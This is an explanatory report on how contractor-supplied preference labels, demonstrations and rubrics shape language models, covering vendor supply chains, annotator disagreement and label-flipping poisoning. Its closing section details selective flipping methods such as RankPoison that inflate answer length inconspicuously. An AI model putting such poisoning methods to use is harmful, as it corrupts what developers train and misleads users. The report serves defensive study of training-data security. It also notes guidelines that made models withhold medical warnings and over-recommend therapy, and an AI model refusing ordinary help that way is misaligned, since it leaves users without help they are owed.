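# Securing AI training data that comes from labeling vendors and contractors

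## What data contractors supply and how it enters training

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learns in two broad phases. It first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of documents. Its developer then trains it on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of material so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Much of this material comes from people, and few of them work for the developer. The rest work, mostly as contractors, for outside firms called data vendors, which recruit them and sell their judgments and writing. Annotators compare, score, correct or write material for the vendor, and reviewers, often also contractors, check the annotators' work before the vendor delivers it.

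Anyone who can alter contractor-supplied data can alter what the model learns to say, prefer or refuse. Researchers call this poisoning when it is deliberate. Many harmful items are unintentional, such as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong answer or a conscientious one follows an instruction that makes the model behave in ways its users would not want. The training code processes a wrong label the same way whatever its cause, so an account of the risk has to start with what the files contain and what the code does with them.

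### Labels, demonstrations, red-team data and rubrics

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. A woman who rated Google's Gemini described the work in a September 2025 Guardian article, which Casilli (2025) reposted in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. She saw a prompt, from either a user or a machine, and two sample responses. She chose the response that better fitted her guidelines and rated it for violations of them.

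A demonstration is a response that a person writes for the model to imitate. Annotators may write it from scratch or correct a model's output, and a corrected response can also be used as the preferred response in a comparison with the original. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which relays a WIRED investigation, Google's contract teams of writers, teachers and other specialists edited and rewrote Gemini's responses as well as judging them.

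Red-team data consists of conversations that people write to provoke harmful behavior, together with labels or corrected responses. A developer can use the conversations to test a model, or train on the corrected responses so that the model behaves better when someone tries the same thing again. For this kind of data, the annotator writes the prompt and so also chooses the subject.

A scoring rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points, that an expert writes for one task or a family of tasks. A second model, the grader, checks each response against the list and adds up the points. A pharmacist's rubric for a question about mixing two drugs might give five points for naming the dangerous interaction, give three for telling the user to see her doctor, and subtract four for recommending a dose. The expert never sees most of the responses the grader scores. Altering one line of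 the rubric affects how every response graded with it is scored, while altering a preference label affects only one comparison.

### One comparison, from the screen to the reward model

Suppose a user asks whether she can take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. Response y warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and tells her to ask her pharmacist. Response z tells her not to worry. An annotator clicks y, and the software stores a record with four fields: the prompt x, the responses y and z, and a label w, which is 1 if the annotator preferred y and −1 if the annotator preferred z.

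Many such records together train a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, set out the standard mathematics. The Bradley-Terry model connects the scores with the annotators' choices:

Pr(y preferred to z) = sigmoid(r(x,y) − r(x,z)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

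Here r(x,y) is the score of response y to prompt x. Two equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 for response y gives about 88%. Only the gap between the scores counts. Training then looks for the scores under which the recorded labels are least surprising, which means making this loss as small as possible:

L(r) = − Σ log sigmoid( w × (r(x,y) − r(x,z)) )

The sum runs over all the records. A label flip records the worse response as the better one without altering the prompt or either response, so it only changes w from 1 to −1. The following figures apply the formula to two example gaps. The push is the negative of the loss's slope. A positive push widens the good response's lead, and a negative push shrinks it.

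| Lead of the good response before the update | Label | Probability the reward model gave to this label | Loss | Push on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | honest | 0.62 | 0.47 | +0.38 |
| 0.5 | flipped | 0.38 | 0.97 | −0.62 |
| 2.0 | honest | 0.88 | 0.13 | +0.12 |
| 2.0 | flipped | 0.12 | 2.13 | −0.88 |

Flipping the label reverses the direction of the update and also makes it bigger if the reward model already ranks the pair correctly. Another correct label changes such a model little, while a false one changes it a great deal because it contradicts the model's ranking. The ratio between the two updates is e raised to the correct response's current lead in score, which is about 1.6 in the first case and 7.4 in the second.

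This is less serious than it sounds, because honest labels push back harder as the lead shrinks. If many annotators judged the same pair and a share p of them reversed the label, the opposing pushes would balance at a lead of log((1 − p)/p). That lead is 2.2 with 10% of the labels reversed and 0.85 with 30%, and it reaches zero only when half are reversed. However, this calculation leaves out the other pairs in training, which also affect the lead.

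Developers build the reward model from a trained language model by removing the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into words. The remaining layers convert each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called features. A new final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to produce the score. Every response is scored with the same weights, so an update based on one response changes the weights used to score all the others.

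In a toy version with two features, the first marks responses that warn of a risk and has a weight of 1.2, and the second marks responses that reassure and has a weight of 0.7. The warning about warfarin therefore scores 0.5 higher than the reassurance. With a step size of 0.1, one honest label moves the weights to 1.24 and 0.66, while one flipped label moves them to 1.14 and 0.76. The flipped label also raises reassuring answers relative to warnings on questions about other drugs, although nobody changed the labels on those questions. Real reward models have thousands of features, none so neatly named, but they share features across questions in the same way. This sharing lets a developer teach general behavior from a limited number of comparisons, and it also helps an attacker.

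### From the reward model to the main model

The reward model is only an instrument. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the main model writes responses to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If nothing held it back, the main model would drift toward whatever odd text happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting version. In symbols, training maximizes

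E[ r(x,y) ] − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model under training, π_ref is the starting version, KL measures how far the two differ in the probabilities they give to responses, and τ sets the price of differing. Kusaka and colleagues give the solution of this problem. The best possible model multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r(x,y)/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

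So τ determines how strongly a small change in the scores affects what users read. In the warfarin example, suppose that the starting model gave the two answers an even chance and that there are no other answers. With τ at 0.5, the warning has a probability of 73% if it scores 0.5 higher than the other answer, and 27% if it scores 0.5 lower. With τ at 0.1, those probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7%.

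Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. It turns the solution around: if the best model follows from the scores, one can read the scores off the model. The score of a response becomes τ × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses answer the same prompt, so that term cancels in the subtraction, and the loss becomes

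L(π) = − Σ log sigmoid( w × τ × [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − log( π(z|x) / π_ref(z|x) ) ] )

The label w is in the same place as before, and a flip changes it in the same way. But a flipped label now acts directly on the main model, raising the probability of the bad response relative to the good one. At the start of DPO training, the model and its starting version are identical, so the bracket is zero, and an honest label and a flipped one push the model equally hard in opposite directions. A developer who uses DPO also has no reward model to examine before the damage reaches the product. In theory the two methods have the same optimum, so neither protects against flipped labels.

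Demonstrations enter training more directly than preference labels. In supervised fine-tuning, the usual name for direct imitation, training raises the probability of each successive word of the written response, given the prompt and the words before it. The annotator's exact wording is the target, with no second response for comparison, and Kusaka and colleagues note that this leaves a natural opening for maliciously written pairs of prompt and response. An annotator who writes a three-hundred-word demonstration supplies every word of it, while one who gives a preference label supplies only a binary choice between texts that somebody else selected.

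Kusaka and colleagues regard an annotator who can change only the label as arguably the most realistic attacker on preference training. That seems right for jobs that consist only of choosing between two responses, but many current jobs involve more than that.

### Project Lily, a workflow of 2026

OpenAI's Project Lily is a good example because internal documents from it reached the press. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, is based on instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system, real prompts and an interview with someone who works on those prompts. Hundreds of contractors each select tasks from a dashboard and read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, which can be a whole conversation. They summarize what they believe the user wanted, then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's responses. The scale runs from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's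 *Inside Project Lily*, a second-hand account of the same investigation.

According to the guides, responses should be clear, natural and suitably warm, and the chatbot should avoid flattery and talking as though it were a person. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that the project does not grade facts beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that at least one other team must do so.

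A developer can easily convert scores of this kind into the records described above. If a worker gives one response a six and another a three, the developer can store the first as preferred to the second. Four scored responses yield up to six comparisons, so one dishonest score can enter three of them. It is unknown whether OpenAI does this. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* points out that the leaked material does not even identify the model that the ratings train.

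Some details of the workflow matter for security. Workers write a summary and a critique for each task in addition to scoring, and a developer could train on either text. They also choose their own tasks, so a worker interested in a particular subject may be able to seek it out, to the extent that the dashboard shows subjects in advance. The prompt on the screen may differ from the one the user typed, so an annotator's honest judgment may not apply to the user's actual question. OpenAI told 404 Media that conversations first pass through its Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information and that, by OpenAI's own description, can remove too little or too much.

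### From the developer to the file

Project Lily also shows that more than one firm can stand between a developer and an annotator. IBTimes Australia reports that Crossing Hurdles recruits some of the workers and that they are paid through Mercor, a large data vendor that Meta dropped in April 2026 after a data breach. On other OpenAI work, some contractors check the work of others. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a document for these reviewers, whose checks include looking for AI-written work. According to another internal document, some projects have more than ten thousand contractors.

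In the usual chain, the developer writes or approves the instructions, generates the responses to be compared and sends the tasks to a vendor. The vendor sets them up as a project and finds workers, sometimes through a subcontractor. Annotators do the tasks, and reviewers accept, correct or return them. The vendor then exports the finished records and delivers them as a file. The developer's staff clean the data, mix it with other data and use it in training.

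Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, distinguish between those who create or label data, those who store it, those who decide which items make up a collection, and those who train on it. In contract labeling, the vendor often fills the first three roles, which is convenient for the customer but leaves no other party with an independent copy of what the annotators entered.

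A vendor may supply workers without ever holding the data they produce. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) includes an account from a Kenyan worker at Sama, an outsourcing firm that supplied trainers for Meta's AI systems. She said that the work took place entirely in Meta's software and that Sama's tools only tracked time. She also recalled Meta emptying the task queues around midnight on the day of an embarrassing news story. If this single account is accurate, Sama's managers could influence the data through the workers but had no file to tamper with.

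The best public count of the firms involved comes from Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published in March 2026 by SOMO, a Dutch research center that investigates multinational companies. It cites data from Crunchbase, a business database, showing almost 500 companies active in collecting and labeling data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of them. Amazon appears to work with 18, and Google and Microsoft with 15 each. Of the 30 firms, 20 have their headquarters in the United States, but their annotators may work elsewhere. SOMO used only public sources, and Amazon, Google and Meta had refused in 2025 to name the annotation services they use, so these numbers are minimums.

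SOMO's figures also imply that at least nine vendors serve two or all three of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because these companies account for 48 supplier relationships and the sample holds only 30 suppliers. A person who gained control of a shared vendor's systems could reach more than one developer's data.

AI developers also change vendors quickly, so a list of everyone with access to the data may be out of date within a quarter. Google, which had provided about 30% of Appen's revenue, ended its contract with Appen in 2024 and moved the work to new suppliers. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, and Google soon cut its ties with Scale, reportedly to keep its plans and data from a competitor.

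It is harder to see who does the work below the vendor level. Arends describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. Outlook Business reports that GlobalLogic, the Hitachi subsidiary that supplies many of Google's raters, hired some of them through third-party contractors. Workers may not know which company they are working for either. Brookings cites an investigation that found Kenyan labelers on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned the platform.

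The next table lists what each party can change using only the access its job requires. If someone steals a colleague's password, the row for the colleague's role applies instead.

| Party | What this party can alter | What stays out of reach | How far one change extends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who compares given responses | The label only | Prompt and responses | One comparison |
| Annotator who writes prompts and judges the results, as in red-teaming | Prompt and label | The responses, which a model generates | One conversation, on a subject of the annotator's choosing |
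| Annotator who writes or edits responses | The written text | Other annotators' items | Every word of one demonstration |
| Expert who writes a rubric | The scoring criteria | The responses | Every response that the grader scores with that rubric |
| Developer's or vendor's staff who write the guidelines | The instructions | Individual labels | Every item that annotators judge under that version |
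| Reviewer | The review result: accept, return or correct | Items in other reviewers' queues | Any item in the reviewer's own queue |
| Subcontractor or recruiter | Who gets an account | The data, unless it also runs the platform | Everything its recruits handle |
| Vendor's staff with access to the database or the export | The whole delivery | Other vendors' data | A complete batch |
| Developer's data staff | The whole delivery after it arrives, and the mix of sources | The vendor's own copy | A training run |

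For comparisons, a developer can cheaply reduce the risk that someone at the vendor tampers with the export. The developer either generated the prompts and responses itself or can at least keep a copy of what it sent out. If it checks the returned file against that copy, a dishonest database administrator at the vendor can still change any number of labels but can't add new text unnoticed. The developer can't check demonstrations this way because only the vendor has the originals. Spending a given sum on demonstrations therefore exposes the developer to more risk than spending it on comparisons.

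Reviewers also deserve suspicion, because they can influence other people's labels. The Gemini rater who described the two-response task told the Guardian that a second rater judged the same cases and that the two met to settle differences. In practice, she said, the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer. This procedure produces high recorded agreement, but it lets one forceful person, honest or not, decide labels recorded under someone else's name.

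### Google's statement about its raters

All of this assumes that contractors' judgments reach the model, which Google has disputed for one large group of them. Google told the Guardian that feedback from its suppliers' raters helps it measure how well its systems work, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models." Meta, by contrast, said in a statement in Fortune (2025) that its contractors "help improve training data quality."

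Google's statement may be true, and the raters' accounts are weak evidence against it. The rater who described her work in most detail said that she and her colleagues had no idea how Google used it. But the word "directly" doesn't rule out indirect influence. If a developer has two candidate versions of a model and releases the one that raters prefer, the ratings have shaped the product without entering any training file. Someone trying to cause a particular change this way would have to influence the choice between candidates, and could only select behaviors that the candidates already show.

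A second route is through automatic graders. Slashdot quotes WIRED as reporting, based on internal documents, that GlobalLogic seemed to be using its raters to train a Google system that could rate responses automatically. If Google used such a system to score responses during training, human ratings would influence the model indirectly, much as they do through a reward model. The documents, as quoted, do not show that Google did so.

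The statement also covers only ratings. Outlook Business reports that raters rewrote responses, and one former GlobalLogic worker told the Guardian that she was "entering information into the model," including details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, on which she was no expert. It is unclear what she meant technically, and her text may have gone into a training set, a test set or a data store that the search product uses. A security team at Google could find out by tracing a few hundred such items. A customer who wants assurance should ask for the results of that trace rather than a statement about direct impact.

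### Human data beside AI feedback and automatic checks

Developers have good reasons to use fewer people than they once did. A language model guided by written principles can compare two responses in an annotator's place, at a small fraction of the cost. Some tasks require no judgment, because a program can check whether a math answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. Machines almost certainly score most of the responses used in training. They did so even in the older method, where a reward model scores far more responses than its annotators saw.

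The market for human work has nonetheless grown. AI for Social Impact's *Deep Dive*, a newsletter and not a strong source, puts the vendor Handshake AI's annualized gross revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January 2026. OpenAI's projects with more than ten thousand contractors also suggest growth, and Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it too uses human review to improve its models. One person who had contact with GlobalLogic's raters estimated in The Nation (2025) that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. None of these figures measures how much of a model's behavior comes from human data. Revenue can rise because each item costs more, and experts cost much more than crowd workers.

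Contractors increasingly supply material that machines use to evaluate other machines. Storyboard18 reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors for actual files from their past jobs, with confidential content removed, instead of summaries of the work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, built with its experts and industry partners, test AI agents on multi-hour assignments in banking, law and consulting. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) contains 50 simulated tax cases with 1,789 files, in which an agent must find problems that the client never mentioned. Both benchmarks are tests, and nothing shows that a developer trained on them. But a simulated case with a grading rule can be used for training as readily as for testing, so vendors that can build these tests can also build training exercises.

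This trend makes the data easier to review but gives each mistake more influence. A developer's own specialists can read every one of a few hundred tax cases, which nobody can do with a million comparisons. However, other annotators' honest labels no longer offset a mistake in a grading rule. If the expert who writes the rule gets a deadline wrong, by accident or on purpose, the grader will reward every attempt that uses the wrong deadline.

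## How honest annotators and their instructions shape a model

A vendor can change a model's behavior without anyone doing anything wrong. Suppose that 60% of vendor A's annotators prefer a cautious answer about mixing two drugs to a reassuring one, but only 45% of vendor B's do. A reward model that matched these preferences exactly would score the cautious answer 0.41 higher than the reassuring one with vendor A's labels and 0.20 lower with vendor B's. If the main model is equally likely to give either answer before training and τ is 0.1, as in the warfarin example, it would give the cautious answer 98% of the time after training on vendor A's data and 12% of the time with vendor B's.

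Someone who saw only the two finished models might suspect sabotage. Before a developer attributes any pattern to manipulation, it needs to know how often honest annotators disagree and which preferences they share because the same firm recruited and instructed them.

### Published agreement rates

The usual measure of consistency between annotators is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. When they choose between two responses, random guessing produces 50% agreement on average.

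For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group hired from the same vendors, who took no screening test and contributed no training data, agreed with one another slightly more often, at 77.3%.

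In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. They compared the two groups on about 320 items, which they suspected were unrepresentative. The figure isn't directly comparable to InstructGPT's 73%, though *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) wrongly gives it as agreement among the annotators.

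Other projects used different people. OpenAI's earlier work on summaries included its own researchers in the comparison, in both *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020). *Safe RLHF* (2023) used crowdworkers, *RMB* (2024) used students, and *HREF* (2024) used native English speakers with university degrees.

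| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with Scale AI's labelers, where guessing gives 25% | 38% on sentiment, 46% on summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with researchers | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training contractors with one another | 72.6% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
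| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers with one another, one overall question | 61.7% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers with one another, separate questions | 69.0% on helpfulness, 66.5% on safety |
| *RMB* | Students with one another | 70% on helpfulness, 86% on harmlessness |
| *HREF* | Degree-holding native speakers with one another | 67.0% |

OpenAI's researchers, who designed the summary task, agreed with one another no more often than their labelers agreed with them, so expertise and goodwill evidently don't remove disagreement. The wording of the question also matters. Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately instead of deciding how much of one to trade for the other.

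### Why disagreement is not the same as error

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example in which 22 people compared two summaries and split 11 to 11, while the vote on another pair was unanimous. The tie doesn't mean anyone made a mistake, because the two summaries may have been about equally good.

An agreement rate doesn't show whether annotators disagree because of mistakes, close calls or differences in taste. Two annotators would agree 73% of the time if every pair had a correct answer and each annotator found it 84% of the time. They would also agree 73% of the time if neither made mistakes but 54% of the pairs were so close that both chose at random. The rate would be the same if 16% of annotators consistently wanted the opposite of what the other 84% wanted. A vendor could reduce mistakes with better training, but training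 annotators to ignore real differences in taste would only hide those differences from the developer.

Annotators also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where someone rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM, a 2024 dataset of rated chatbot responses, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 such cases. One annotator scored the reply to "Hello" 10, then 50, then 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 16.7% of scores for prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

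A security team that found the reactor scores in a vendor's delivery would have good reason to investigate. But an annotator with no malicious intent could give the same two scores by reading carelessly or making up a judgment on the spot.

### Whom the vendor recruits

Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues expected good writers to be good judges, so they evaluated these workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They restricted recruitment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to the United States after spot-checks suggested that workers elsewhere produced worse data, although they did not study this systematically. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's annotators were largely white.

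These were sensible ways to find good conversationalists, but they also determined whose idea of "helpful" the model would learn. Anthropic mostly let the workers define helpfulness and harmfulness for themselves. It told them that lying isn't helpful, but they still often preferred responses with broken web links. Training on those choices rewards a model for including links even when they don't work.

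Recruitment could affect a model, but the size of the effect is hard to measure. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four groups at a time, and tested how well the models predicted the remaining group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose labels had been in the training data. Replacing some contractors with others from the same pool therefore made little difference. The experiment can't show what would have happened with a pool from another country, or one that a vendor had selected for different skills.

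Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent people were, so personal background doesn't identify erratic annotators. Those traits may still affect what people prefer when they are consistent.

### Did annotators' English teach models to "delve"?

The best-known claim about annotators' background comes from a 2024 Guardian column by Alex Hern, which argued that ChatGPT overuses "delve" because the word is common in Nigerian business English and African workers helped train the model. If Hern was right, a vendor's choice of country changed the vocabulary of a model used by millions of people.

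Studies of text collections give Hern's claim little support. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses in scientific abstracts and found that none of the national varieties of English it checked used them especially often. However, most of these national collections hold only about a million words. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) reports that "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words in online news between 2018 and 2022, so a collection of that size would probably contain the phrase only once or twice. The same paper checked a far larger body of news and found the highest rates in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, with lower rates in Nigeria and Ghana. This is stronger evidence against Hern's claim, though it comes from news rather than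 business English.

Indian annotators may have taught ChatGPT the word "delve." Juzek and Ward tested a similar idea by asking 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with the overused words and one without. They showed no significant preference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the other abstract. They may have learned by then to associate the word with ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence of what annotators liked in 2022.

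In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) reported a second experiment that was larger and better designed. They first compared how two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one before and one after training on human preferences, continued 9,853 medical abstracts. Use of "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 times per million words. The later version had also undergone other training, but Juzek and Ward considered human feedback the most likely cause.

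They then recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. Each participant chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the words that the later Llama favored and the other with few. The researchers left out "delve" and other notorious words. They excluded 187 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time.

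A preference this small can still have a large effect, since the formula that turned vendor A's 60% into 98% turns 52.4% into 72%. But the preference itself is less certain. Juzek and Ward report a significant result from a test that treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. They also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between participants, but the test they report for it compares the estimate with zero instead of one half, which would mean no preference. By their figures, 52.4% is about 1.5 standard errors above one half, below the usual threshold for significance.

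Even a firm result would not have confirmed Hern's claim, because the experiment had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward accept that age, dialect or the task itself could explain the preference. Hurried readers anywhere might take an impressive word as a sign of quality. Human feedback probably contributes to models' odd vocabulary, but nobody has shown that annotators' dialect does. Investigators shouldn't treat a model's strange verbal habit as evidence of the annotators' nationality, and certainly not as evidence of tampering.

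### What the instructions decide

Annotators often follow a rulebook rather than their own tastes. Surge AI, whose clients include Google and OpenAI, left one on a public web page. Inc. reported in *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) that the 83-page "Updated Safety Guidance" told workers how to judge chatbot responses on subjects from medicine to hate speech. Surge took it down after Inc. asked about it.

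Many of the document's rulings depend on small differences in wording. A chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but may give a general explanation if the user asks how people do it. It should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but it may tell an inoffensive joke about them. It can't explain how to make a 3D-printed gun, but it can describe how manufacturers make guns. Workers were to mark claims about AI taking over the world as unrelated to safety. Reasonable people could disagree about each of these rulings, but whoever wrote the document decided them for every worker who used it.

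The document also prohibits medical advice without exception and tells workers to favor a disclaimer that sends the user to a professional. In the warfarin example, an honest annotator following this rule would have to prefer a bare refusal to the response that warned of bleeding. A thousand annotators applying the rule would agree almost perfectly, and a model trained on their labels would learn to withhold the warning.

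Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, but it was last updated in July 2024, a year before the article. Inc. did not show that any client had trained a model on labels made under these rules.

Workers read in the introduction that the new rules allowed chatbots to do more than before, and that anyone who kept marking responses unsafe despite personally thinking them fine was probably "misreading the rules or overthinking it." An experiment outside language models suggests that people can learn a rule without fully accepting it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught participants that the better of two paths was always the one with the higher score so far. Participants rated their personal agreement with this rule at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed).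 Those who learned a rule based on the highest possible final score averaged 6.3. A developer who receives labels made under a disputed rule can't tell from the file how many annotators would have chosen differently.

An instruction can cause problems in training even when workers follow it faithfully. When Anthropic collected its early data, it asked red-teamers to choose the more harmful of two responses and continue the conversation from there, because this suited its research on attacks. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. Many of their earlier models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which the researchers attributed to too much training for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

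### Developers' specifications and the averaging of many judgments

Honest annotators can produce harmful training data if the developer's instructions are harmful. Developers can argue that a vendor's habits count for little because developers write the specifications and average over many people, and some do write detailed rules. According to Marketing AI Institute, citing a Reuters investigation, Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist approved a 200-page guide to what its chatbots could say. The guide permitted romantic conversations with children, as well as false medical claims if the chatbot added a disclaimer. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it was revising it. A contractor who labeled data according to this guide would have done what the developer wanted, and any security review that looked only for dishonest workers would have passed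 the data.

However, vendors sometimes fill gaps that developers leave. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*, which quotes Business Insider, describes a spreadsheet that Anthropic attributes to Surge. The spreadsheet listed sources that were approved for work on Claude, such as Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine, and sources that were banned, including The New York Times and Reddit. Anthropic, which found out about the list from a reporter, said that it had not known of it and that the vendor had made it "without our involvement." Favoring a medical journal over Reddit is defensible, but someone at the vendor was apparently deciding which sources Claude should learn from without the developer's knowledge.

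Majority voting works well against independent mistakes. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If each annotator is right 84% of the time, a majority of three is right 93% of the time. The same arithmetic underrepresents honest minority preferences. If 16% of annotators prefer a different kind of answer, their preference wins only 7% of three-person votes.

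Adding annotators from the same source doesn't correct a leaning they share. Vendor A could hire ten thousand more people and still deliver labels that favor the cautious answer 60% of the time. Some datasets also average over fewer people's judgments than their size suggests. In Anthropic's project, each worker chose between responses within their own conversation, so normally only one person judged a given pair. The reward model combined choices from different conversations, but a few workers had made most of the choices.

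Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that annotators' inconsistent judgments push the data toward permissiveness. In PluriHarms, the more consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Harsh raters may also look consistent because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves. Under either explanation, a routine decision about whose labels to keep can change which requests a model learns to refuse.

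Checking the trained model with the same vendor's workers won't reveal a leaning they share, because they will approve of what they taught it. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" in 2019. A developer can learn more by sending the same comparisons to two vendors with identical instructions, to isolate the effect of recruitment, or to one vendor with two versions of the instructions, to isolate the effect of the wording. If the judgments are spread over many annotators, 300 comparisons per vendor would very probably reveal a gap as large as the one between vendors A and B. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap would require about 1,600 per vendor. The developer can then compare later deliveries with these results, if it also records when the vendor changed its workforce or guidelines.

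## Estimating the damage from false preference labels

Suppose an investigation shows that 5% of the labels in a delivery are hostile. The harm depends on how divided honest annotators are, where the false labels fall and what else the attacker could change. Vendor A's drug question gives a simple first estimate. Honest annotators there prefer the cautious answer 60% of the time. If hostile annotators supply a share x of the labels on that question and always choose the reassuring answer, the cautious answer wins only 0.6 × (1 − x) of the comparisons. The same formulas as before, with τ at 0.1, then give these results:

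| Hostile share of labels on the question | Comparisons the cautious answer wins | How often the trained model gives the cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% |
| 5% | 57% | 94% |
| 10% | 54% | 83% |
| 20% | 48% | 31% |

The two answers tie when x reaches 1 − 0.5/h, where h is the share of honest annotators who prefer the cautious one. That threshold is 17% if 60% of them prefer it, and 44% if 90% do. The more evenly honest annotators are split, the smaller the x needed to change which answer wins.

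The share x refers only to labels on that question. If 1,000 labels in a delivery of 100,000 are hostile, the overall share is 1%, which would hardly matter if they were spread evenly. But if an annotator put them all in the 4,000 comparisons about drug interactions, the hostile share there would be 25%, and the model would give the cautious answer 12% of the time.

This arithmetic treats each question separately, but a real reward model shares features across questions, so researchers have had to measure the effect by training models on altered data. Most of the experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old. They differ most in whether the attacker could change only the labels, the prompts as well, or the whole comparison.

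### Changing labels only

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, simulated an attacker who wanted a model to give longer answers, which cost customers more when a service charges by length. They used Meta's LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights, and a public set of about 330,000 comparisons that annotators had judged for harmlessness. They flipped 5% of the labels, using a method called RankPoison to select pairs in which the rejected response was much longer and a flip would have little effect on the safety ranking.

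After reinforcement learning, the model's answers averaged 86 tokens (words or pieces of words), up from 63 with honest labels, and were longer than the honestly trained model's on 73.1% of prompts. When the researchers instead chose at random among the pairs with a longer rejected response, the figure was 57.1%. Random flips did more damage to safety. The share of harmful answers was 7.4% with honest labels, 9.9% with selected flips and 13.7% with random ones. The selected flips were therefore less conspicuous as well as more effective at lengthening answers.

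The reward model had changed only moderately. It gave the longer response the higher score in 50% of test pairs, compared with 42% before, and its accuracy on safety fell by one percentage point. Reinforcement learning with this reward model made answers 36% longer. In another test, the researchers flipped 5% of labels to favor exclamation marks, and the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's responses rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. Honest annotators probably care little about exclamation marks, so their labels would have done little to counteract the false ones.

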